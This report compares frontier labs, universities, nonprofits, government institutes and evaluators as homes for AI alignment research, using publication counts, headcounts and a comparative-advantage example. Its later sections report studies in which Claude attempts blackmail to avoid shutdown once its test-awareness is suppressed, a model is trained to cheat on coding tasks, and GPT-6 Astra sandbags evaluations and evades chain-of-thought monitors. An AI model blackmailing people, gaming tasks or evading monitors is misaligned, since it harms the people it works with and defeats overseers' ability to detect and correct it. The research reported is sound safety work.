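# Which organizations suit which AI alignment problems

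## What kinds of safety work and what kinds of organization are being matched?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train a system on a stand-in, such as human approval, and the system may learn to win approval without doing what they wanted. AI safety is the wider field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Misaligned systems are unsafe by this definition, and so are obedient systems that criminals use to cause harm.

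People do this work in companies, universities, charities and government offices, and some do it alone on a grant. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. The field has grown a good deal since, but where each person works still matters to anyone choosing a job or making a grant.

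### Six homes for research

In this report, an organizational form is a type of research setting, defined by who funds it, who makes the decisions, what access it has and what it may publish.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI is one, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others. The money comes from customers and investors, and safety researchers compete with both for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models that competition from a reference split of 50 percent of computing for research on stronger models, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. (That is the baseline of a model, so nobody should take it for a particular lab's accounts.)

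University professors teach, supervise students and run research groups. Stuart Russell founded one such group, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Public grants usually fund computer science research, but US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Private donors are therefore important for alignment research at universities too.

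Those donors matter even more to dedicated nonprofits, which are charity-funded research organizations outside universities whose main purpose is AI safety. One example is Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By Transformer's count, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

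An independent researcher does safety research on personal grants, without an employer directing the work. Alex Altair is one, though he was recently vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail, so the category overlaps with small nonprofits.

A government AI institute is a taxpayer-funded state body that tests or researches advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI also created The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that typically makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

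Third-party evaluators are organizations that test the models or safety claims of a developer they are not part of. METR, which began as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gets most of its funding from foundations, individual donors and pooled philanthropic funds. It also lists UK AISI among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, but it uses significant amounts of free model access.

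The six labels describe roles, and one organization can fill two. METR is both a nonprofit and an evaluator, and UK AISI is both an institute and an evaluator. The labels also leave out the banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a practitioner at a software company, argues that these firms need their own safety staff, because failures such as an attacker redirecting an AI agent occur only once the agent has real data and permissions. That seems right for monitoring and security, but it applies less to alignment research, the subject of this report.

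### Where the homes differ

Access to models is the difference people mention first, but it is a bundle of several things. *Let's have more partial insiders*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what lab employees have, including access to a model's internal parameters and training data, high usage limits, knowledge of what the lab will train next, and a hearing with its leaders. A partial insider is a non-employee who has some of these things. The essay argues that labs choose how to bundle them and could choose differently. Transformer reports that even some lab employees have little more access than academics do.

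Computing power is harder to negotiate. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024. It also reports that the US government's $1.5 billion for non-defence academic AI research was equal to what Google spent on DeepMind alone.

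Universities give researchers more time than labs do. A doctoral student can stay with one question for years, and Bilal Chughtai, in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written just before he joined a lab's safety team, calls the PhD an unusually good place to develop research taste. He expects that most people would struggle to pursue their own highly exploratory ideas at a lab. But academia is also slow, and a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may see little point in a six-year degree, or even in the three months that a fast conference takes to publish a paper.

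Academics have the most freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He said this shaped which projects people were willing to start. One anonymous former employee is weak evidence about a whole company, but Chughtai also says lab bureaucracy makes it hard to publish papers and release code.

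The same organizational structure helps when a result should stay private. Labs can bind staff with confidentiality agreements, restrict who sees what and pay for security. A person working alone can't offer much of this, which is presumably why *Let's have more partial insiders* recommends that independent researchers who want sensitive access join or build an organization first.

Only states have legal powers to compel anyone, and even a government institute has them only if a legislature grants them. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

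An organization's credibility depends on the audience. One expert interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) warned that companies have business incentives to make their models seem extremely robust. Another suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against work from traditional academia. According to the interviews, nonprofits and companies also often lack the formal ethics review that universities routinely have, and this hinders experiments on human subjects.

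Working conditions also differ. Labs offer experienced colleagues, mentoring and high pay. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Professors mentor students as part of the job, but independent researchers have to find their own mentors and their next grant. Anyone whose funding runs out in a year will be wary of taking on a five-year problem.

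### Three kinds of work, and the usual way of assigning them

Frontier-scale empirical work means experiments that need the most capable models, access to their training process, or very large amounts of computing power. Chughtai's examples include "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous flaw so they can test remedies. Another is scalable oversight, the search for ways people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

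Theoretical alignment research covers definitions, arguments and proofs about how AI systems could be made to do what people intend, including conceptual work that is not yet mathematical. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers usually look for a property that a safe system ought to have, then try to design algorithms with that property or ways to check for it. A standard example is "Eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to report truthfully what it knows.

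Evaluation means testing models and the claims developers make about them. It includes red-teaming, in which people search systematically for ways to make a model misbehave. It also includes scrutinizing safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues define as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

The common view assigns frontier-scale experiments to the labs, theory to academics and independents, and evaluation to independent bodies. OpenAI likewise describes labs as uniquely placed for research that depends on frontier models and significant computing power, and it wants outsiders to pursue conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas. Chughtai supports independent evaluation because evaluators outside the labs can openly challenge a lab's position, for instance by arguing that a past release was dangerous.

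This scheme has problems even before anyone looks at results. It defines evaluation by its purpose and the other two categories by their methods, so a test of a new model for dangerous abilities is both evaluation and frontier-scale empirical work, and the scheme assigns it to two places. It also has no obvious place for the many experiments that researchers can run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Labs do some theory too, and 80,000 Hours points to a group at Google DeepMind that studies the incentives of AI systems mathematically.

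### Comparative advantage

People often defend the common view by saying that each kind of organization has a "comparative advantage". In the economics of trade, where David Ricardo developed the idea in 1817, the party with a comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up the least other valuable work by doing it. That party may not be the one that is best at the task.

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a lab team can complete either 4 audits of AI models or 3 units of theory in a year. An outside team can complete either 1 audit or 2 units of theory in the same time, so the lab team would complete more of either.

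| Invented figures | Audits per year | Units of theory per year | Theory given up per audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab team | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Outside team | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab team, if the public credits its audits at 20% | 0.8 | 3 | 3.75 |

For each audit it does, the lab gives up three quarters of a unit of theory, while the outside team gives up two units. So the lab should audit and the outside team should do theory, which yields 4 audits and 2 units of theory. If they swapped, they would produce 1 audit and 3 units of theory. They could produce 1 audit and 4.25 units if the outside team stayed on theory and the lab spent a quarter of its year on the audit and the rest on theory.

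Now suppose that the audits are of the lab's own models, and that the public gives a lab's audit of itself only 20 percent of the credit it gives an outside audit. The lab's 4 audits then count as 0.8. The lab gives up 3.75 units of theory for each credited audit, while the outside team gives up 2, so the outside team should now do the auditing. The pair then produces 1 credited audit and 3 units of theory, compared with 0.8 credited audits and 2 units of theory if the lab audits. On these figures, the lab should audit only if the public gives its self-audits more than 37.5 percent credit.

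Access can also reverse the answer. If the lab opened its systems so that the outside team could complete 3 audits a year, the team would give up only two thirds of a unit of theory for each audit. The outside team should then do the audits even if the public believed everything the lab published. Much of the division of labour that seems natural may therefore depend on how labs choose to grant access.

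Ricardo also assumed that workers stay in their own country, but AI researchers can change employers. If the outside team joined the lab and became as productive as its existing staff, the two teams could produce 4 audits and 3 units of theory. If the lab's audits received full public credit, there would be no reason to keep the teams apart. At 20 percent credit, however, the two lab teams would need to do 5 audits to get 1 credited audit, leaving time for only 2.25 units of theory. A lab and a separate outside team could produce 1 credited audit and 3 units of theory.

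OpenAI writes that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Labs could still be better at those inquiries than other organizations, because comparative advantage also depends on what their staff and chips would otherwise be doing. In a company, that includes serving customers and building stronger models, which a charity doesn't have to give up.

### Counterfactual impact, and who will actually do the work

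The calculation is slightly different for someone choosing a job. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person, grant or organization. If the runner-up for a lab post would have done 90 percent as well (another invented figure), the person who takes it adds the remaining 10 percent, plus the runner-up's work elsewhere, minus the work the person would otherwise have done. Chughtai reports that far more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, and is unsure how much worse the next-best candidate usually is. This is hard to determine because nobody can observe how the runner-up would have done in the same job.

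Arguments about where research belongs tend to treat several questions as one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI safety* pointed out that wanting academics to do a lot of good safety research, which hardly anyone disputes, is different from wanting funders to stop paying independent researchers and nonprofits. "Who is best at this task?" is about skill and equipment, and in the invented example the answer is always the lab. "Who should do it?" also depends on what each party would give up and whose results people will believe. "Who will do it?" depends on pay, permission and career prospects.

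Incentives inside labs are the more familiar worry. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, in which a grantmaker argues for the kind of funding it provides, holds that labs have reason to prefer solutions that improve their financial position. But researchers outside the labs don't necessarily work on what the labs neglect. A commenter on Chughtai's essay found it hard to justify, on altruistic grounds, how many of them do the same kinds of safety research as people inside. Fashion and funding explain some of this overlap. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, attribute the rush into mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside a neural network) partly to students needing advisors and funders needing grant recipients.

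For audits, having permission matters more than whether the work is fashionable. A lab can test its own models whenever it likes, while an outside team needs donors and, for anything beyond the public product, the lab's consent. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside frontier companies might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

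## Who publishes which safety research now?

Several teams have counted papers or people, and their counts are a partial test of the usual division of labour between labs, universities and outside evaluators. The teams define "safety" differently, and none covers all six kinds of organization equally well, so their counting methods matter.

### The labs' papers, 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to find every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 topics, using a language model as a check. They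 missed some papers at first because of faulty code, and finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024.

In the corrected version, 31 papers (39 percent) are about better ways of training models on human feedback, especially where people struggle to judge the output. Another 19 (24 percent) are on mechanistic interpretability. Ten (13 percent) are on robustness, which means behaving well on strange or hostile inputs, and 9 (11 percent) are on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. Honesty and power-seeking have three papers each. Unlearning, which removes dangerous abilities from a model, has two, and so does building systems that are safe by design. One paper (1 percent) is on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues found none on multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and none on controlling models that may be misaligned.

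Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers that human raters prefer, tops this list because the method, which began as a safety technique, also made chatbots more helpful and so gave companies commercial reasons to work on it. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability results are fairly harmless to publish, whereas some robustness papers could help attackers beat a defence. This may explain interpretability's high share. Their count includes only papers the companies released, so it may understate robustness research in particular.

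The bottom of the list is out of date. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists a control team at Anthropic and a "loss of control" team at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's publications that year included SHADE-Arena, which tests AI agents for sabotage and tests the monitors meant to catch them, and a study of lie-detection methods on a collection of dishonest models. The lie-detection study is close to the model-organisms work that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to have little reason to pursue. Anyone who chose control research in mid-2024 because the labs weren't publishing on it had competition from at least two of them by the end of 2025.

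Multi-agent safety has changed less. Arb Research names Google DeepMind among the field's funders, but estimates that only about 10 people across all employers work on the theory and 10 to 15 on practical tools.

### Five companies and six universities

Delaney and colleagues studied only companies, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and from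 Delaney and colleagues' earlier dataset.

A keyword search and then an OpenAI language model narrowed the collection to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories using its title and abstract. The definition of safety here is much wider than the one Delaney and colleagues used, and includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products on their users.

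The universities wrote most of these papers, 795 against the companies' 383. Because many papers have authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. This reduces the total from 1,178 to 693, of which the universities have 438, or 63 percent, and the companies 255. The sample includes only six universities, so the share for academia as a whole must be higher. The companies devote more of their generative AI research to safety, about one paper in six against the universities' one in eight. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities.

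Companies and academics differ more in what they publish on than in how much they publish. Companies publish mostly on alignment and testing, and their work on both grew quickly over the period. Their work on ethics and bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to it. Companies gave low priority throughout the period to policy and to the effects of products after release, and they published very little on the safety of AI agents. Contrary to the usual scheme, then, companies write many evaluation papers, though this doesn't show whether anyone should rely on a company's evaluation of its own model.

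Strauss and colleagues are most worried about what happens after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, again after dividing the credit. That is 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The gap is widest on misinformation (53 university papers to 8) and medicine (53 to 9), and nearly disappears on factual accuracy and coding errors (28 to 24). The keywords were narrow, so the ratios between the two groups are more trustworthy than the low totals. The medical search, for example, relied on words like "hospital" and "clinician" and probably missed papers that mention only patients.

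Even 6 percent is not much, and universities may find it hard to do more because companies hold the logs that show how people use their products and what goes wrong. Outsiders work from press reports and a few old collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid publishing on these harms because the results could hurt sales or invite lawsuits, and they also blame a preoccupation with existential risk. Counting papers can't separate those two explanations. The second would also apply to some university groups, and Strauss and colleagues include Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley among them.

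Theory is largely missing from this comparison because the OpenAlex sample includes only papers with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. A proof about idealized agents would rarely contain such a term.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The number of public generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and they point to its growing responsibility for the Gemini product. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no product to protect. The database may have been slow to add recent papers, in which case less research is being held back than the drop suggests.

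### Citations

Companies' papers have far more citations than universities' papers. Across all generative AI research in the sample, with credit divided, the companies' 1,527 papers have 119,845 citations, or 78 per paper, and the universities' 3,578 papers have 78,858, or 22 per paper. OpenAI averages 278 and Anthropic 131, while the University of Washington has the highest average of the universities, at 30. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities.

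Choice of topic doesn't explain the whole gap. Strauss and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for a paper's category and whether it was about safety. They estimated that a company paper has up to about a 9 percent chance of being in the most-cited 1 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent at most for a university paper.

These totals depend heavily on a few papers. The data omit the roughly 13,000 citations of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, by Long Ouyang and colleagues. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters.

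Citations show whose safety work other researchers notice and build on. A funder who wants to change the direction of the field should probably care about the gap, but should not read it as a difference in quality. A paper from OpenAI describes methods behind products that millions of people use, and other developers cite it when they copy those methods. Strauss and colleagues themselves point out that academics often establish the fundamental concepts that companies later refine.

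### People and output by research agenda

Arb Research's review is the best source that includes nonprofits, government institutes and people working alone. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and lists about 800 links under some 70 research agendas. The team searched a preprint server for phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI alignment", collected papers by about 120 known safety researchers, and went through the year's posts on the main alignment forums. A language model first sorted more than 3,000 candidates, and people did the rest. The team spent only about two hours on each agenda.

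The review also estimates how many full-time-equivalent researchers work on each agenda. The methods section explains how the team found its links but not how it estimated these headcounts, many of which are ranges spanning a factor of ten. They are best treated as informed guesses.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
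| Red-teaming | 100+ | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 |
| Safeguards around deployed models | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding, an interpretability method | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 6 |

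The largest group, which is not in the table, works on iterative alignment, Arb Research's term for repeatedly adjusting a model until its outputs improve. Arb estimates that more than 500 people do this work "in some sense". The labs' product-training teams do most of it.

By contrast, very few people work on theory, even by the high estimates. The review lists nine theoretical agendas and gives headcounts for eight of them. The low estimates total 14 people and the high ones 73, probably with some people counted more than once. Most are individuals or small teams, although UK AISI funds five to ten people who try to prove that a safety method would work given enough resources. The true number could be higher because the search terms may have missed university mathematicians who do relevant work without calling it AI safety.

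The number of papers is a poor measure of effort, as the safeguards row shows. More than 100 people work on the classifiers and monitors that block dangerous requests, but the review lists only six outputs for that work. It lists ten for natural abstractions, which at most 10 people work on. Engineers who protect a product succeed if it holds up, whether or not they write a paper, while a theorist has little except writing to show for a year's work.

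A count of papers also misses much of the writing. The ten outputs under agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are, include Alex Altair's essay on the field and his report on running a fellowship. According to Arb Research, a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the reports of around 60 pages that accompany new models. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Strauss and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards but counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, for which the universities had no equivalent in the data.

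Arb Research's own totals are also rough. The same work can appear under several agendas, and the red-teaming list includes Anthropic's auditing tool Petri twice. A commenter from AE Studio found that the entry on the company's research had three real links with invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The list now has the correct titles. Mistakes like this matter more when comparing two agendas of similar size than when looking at the large differences in the table.

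### Where the researchers work

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* looks at employers rather than publications. He searched for organizations with the help of Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then visited their websites and estimated their full-time staff. In September 2025, he estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety, twice his estimate for 2022, and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 100. The technical side grew by about 21 percent a year, close to Arb Research's figure of 20 percent for the field.

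McAleese groups his organizations by topic. Adding up the technical ones by type of employer gives roughly this:

| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofits and training programmes | 270 | 44% |
| University groups | 130 | 21% |
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Startups and other companies | 75 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

The nonprofit figure is the least certain because the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The table uses 40; using 10 would reduce the nonprofit total to about 240 people. The total also includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train or host other researchers. People on personal grants hardly appear, since the list starts from organizations.

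The university figure is almost certainly too low. A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. A professor whose students all work on making language models reliable might never use the term "AI safety". McAleese agreed. His list has no group from the University of Washington, for instance, one of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues chose for their large contribution to AI research.

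He also seems to have undercounted the labs. He gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. Arb Research lists 17 people at OpenAI under the heading "some names", and it lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, which would average about three people each if his total were right. Arb Research also puts safety staff at less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, and at less than 1 percent at the company with the lowest share.

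McAleese's count of 90 lab researchers and Arb Research's count of more than 500 differ mostly because they define alignment work differently. Arb Research's broad definition includes training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which a narrower definition would treat as product development. Olson (2026), in the March opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries a few hundred passengers, so her estimate falls somewhere between the other two. All three could be about right for different sets of jobs.

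## Which safety work has to be done inside a frontier lab?

By McAleese's figures, frontier labs employ about 15 percent of technical safety researchers, but they have models, data and powers that everyone else has to ask for. Some studies are impossible without these. Fewer studies have to be done inside a lab than the usual division of labour suggests, because outsiders can run many of the same experiments on open-weight models and labs sometimes share part of what they have.

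### What a lab has by default

A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Customers of a closed model can't see its weights or activations. Lab staff can read and edit the activations. They can also load checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training, to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

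Labs also hold the training data, the practice tasks, and the reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These help researchers trace a fault to its cause. If a model flatters its users, for instance, they can check whether the reward model gave flattery high scores. Outsiders can show that the model flatters users, but they have to guess why.

Researchers can use logs of user conversations to measure how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. An artificial test may show that a model can deceive people, but researchers need real logs to tell whether this happens in one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million.

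Lab staff can test a model before release, when a bad result might still delay it. They can also run experiments that require changing how the company trains or deploys a model, such as training a frontier model twice, with and without some safety measure, or running a monitor over all of a product's traffic to learn how much the monitor costs and how many false alarms it raises.

A job at a lab doesn't guarantee this access, since some employees have little more of it than academics do. Anyone joining a lab for the access has reason to ask what the particular team can use.

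### Reading what Claude leaves unwritten

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used nearly everything on this list for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which looked for concepts that Claude models work with internally but don't write down.

A model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for a given word form a long list of numbers, h. The team measured how a tiny change in h would change the model's final layer, both at that word and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix known as a Jacobian. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general habits with the accidents of that prompt, so the team averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then calculated

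scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here J is the averaged Jacobian for the layer, and norm rescales the result. W, the model's own matrix, converts final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those h makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The team named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

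One experiment tested whether these words affect the model's answers or just accompany them. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the activation pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then applied the lens to a staged scenario in which Claude, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before Claude had written anything, and Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the team removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 percent. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent. Good behaviour in a safety test may therefore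 depend partly on the model recognizing the test.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has a reservation about this experiment. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), he points out that removing the patterns may just stop the model from writing words like "test". That alone would change the text that follows, whatever is happening inside the model. He still expects a real effect in the direction the team reported.

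Other parts of the study depended on having earlier versions of the models. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "dangerous" and "WARNING" appeared in the finished model's readout while it was still processing the message. The base model's readout had "pain", "now" and "feels".

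The team also examined four checkpoints from a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were absent from the clean checkpoint. They appeared after the model trained on documents describing the cheating, before it had practised any coding. They became more frequent with practice, and later safety training reduced but did not eliminate them.

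Finally, the team took 10,000 task prompts from Anthropic's production training environments, let Claude Haiku 4.5 start on each task, and interrupted it with a question about its principles. They trained it to answer with a thoughtful reflection. The model was more honest in later tests, even though nobody interrupted it. On a benchmark where an AI agent has invented a software bug and must report on its progress, average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose back to 0.22 when the team removed the ethics-related patterns that training had strengthened.

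| Step in the study | What Anthropic supplied | What an outsider could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the lens and swap concepts | Activations of closed Claude models | The same on an open-weight model |
| Compare a finished model with its base model | Both versions of a production model | The same, if a developer releases both |
| Follow cheating through training | Four checkpoints and production coding tasks | Train a cheating model from an open-weight one |
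| Examine transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release | An unreleased model and its internals | Nothing without Anthropic's permission |
| Train a model to reflect | Production task prompts and Haiku's weights | Use public tasks and an open-weight model |

### OpenAI's test of written reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI runs monitors that check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors are useful only as long as the text shows what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

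OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign of secret messages within innocent-looking text. Astra's system card, as quoted by the news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

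The overview also reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of this improvement could be due to Astra's misbehaviour being harder to detect. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. The J-lens is one candidate, and Nanda sees such tools as a backup for when written reasoning becomes less informative.

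An outsider could have done very little of OpenAI's study, because it required access to Astra before its release, the internal Codex tasks, and the monitors that protect OpenAI's systems. After the release, anyone who could see Astra's full chain of thought could instruct Astra to evade their own monitor. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors.

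Finding the cause of the drop in monitorability would be harder still. OpenAI had changed both the mix of data in Astra's early training and the grading in its later training. Fortune (2026) reports that it had also adopted looped Transformers, a design in which a model can run its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. The experts Fortune interviewed didn't necessarily blame that design. Settling the question would require training versions of Astra that differ in one respect at a time, and only OpenAI can do that.

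### How far open-weight models can replace access

A replication has directly tested how much Anthropic's study depended on closed models. Nanda and two junior researchers he was mentoring, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Anthropic had sent them an early draft of the paper, but they used none of Anthropic's models.

Nanda's team clearly reproduced the results on handling several languages and recognizing misspelled words. Swapping a concept that the model had silently chosen had a weak effect in the expected direction. Asking the model to hold something in mind while copying text worked moderately well. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to his team's mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities.

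The work needed few resources. The team used 25 short prompts where Anthropic had used 1,000, and a coding agent that had the paper could do much of the programming. They also tried the method on a much larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. That run used four prompts and took about an hour on eight specialized chips, though they checked the result only lightly.

They also found that Chinese phrases meaning things like "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when it processed ambiguous sentences, such as puns or lines of verse that looked like prose. Suppressing these phrases made Qwen worse at recognizing the kind of text it was given. Nanda calls this new finding preliminary.

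Outsiders had enough access to discover all this first, because the method needs only a model's weights. But the arithmetic and poetry experiments, which were among those Nanda found most convincing in Claude, were the ones that failed in Qwen, so a team that began with Qwen might have seen a fainter pattern and moved on. Outsiders have had an easier start since publication, because Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a public version of the code and an online demonstration that uses open-weight models.

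The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many benchmarks and finds an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes the index, had earlier estimated three months and 7 points. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

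Four months hardly matters to someone studying how language models in general store the intermediate steps of a calculation, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to warn about a model before its release. The index also measures only ability, so two models with the same score may have been trained very differently. A developer that releases a model's weights may still withhold its training data, reward models and earlier checkpoints.

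Methods and general mechanisms are therefore the findings most likely to transfer from open-weight models to closed ones, while facts about how a particular model behaves transfer badly. For example, researchers could not have learned from studying Qwen how often Claude would attempt blackmail once it stopped recognizing the test, or whether Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors.

This weakens an older argument for working at a lab. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI (Anthropic's technique for training a model with a written set of principles), work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous,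 only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

These are reasons to use capable models, which in 2023 more or less meant working at a lab. The models available to outsiders now lag by only a few months and are well beyond the 2023 frontier, so outsiders can test methods that need scale. The argument about danger has held up better, because a new danger could appear first in a closed model, and four months is a long time to wait for evidence of it.

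### Borrowing access without taking the job

Labs can make people they don't employ partial insiders by giving them access, information or influence separately. A researcher rarely needs all three. An interpretability project might need activations but no say over deployment, and a study of harm to users might need only anonymous totals. Partial insiders can also avoid some of an employee's constraints, including confidentiality agreements, shares in the company, and social pressure not to criticize colleagues.

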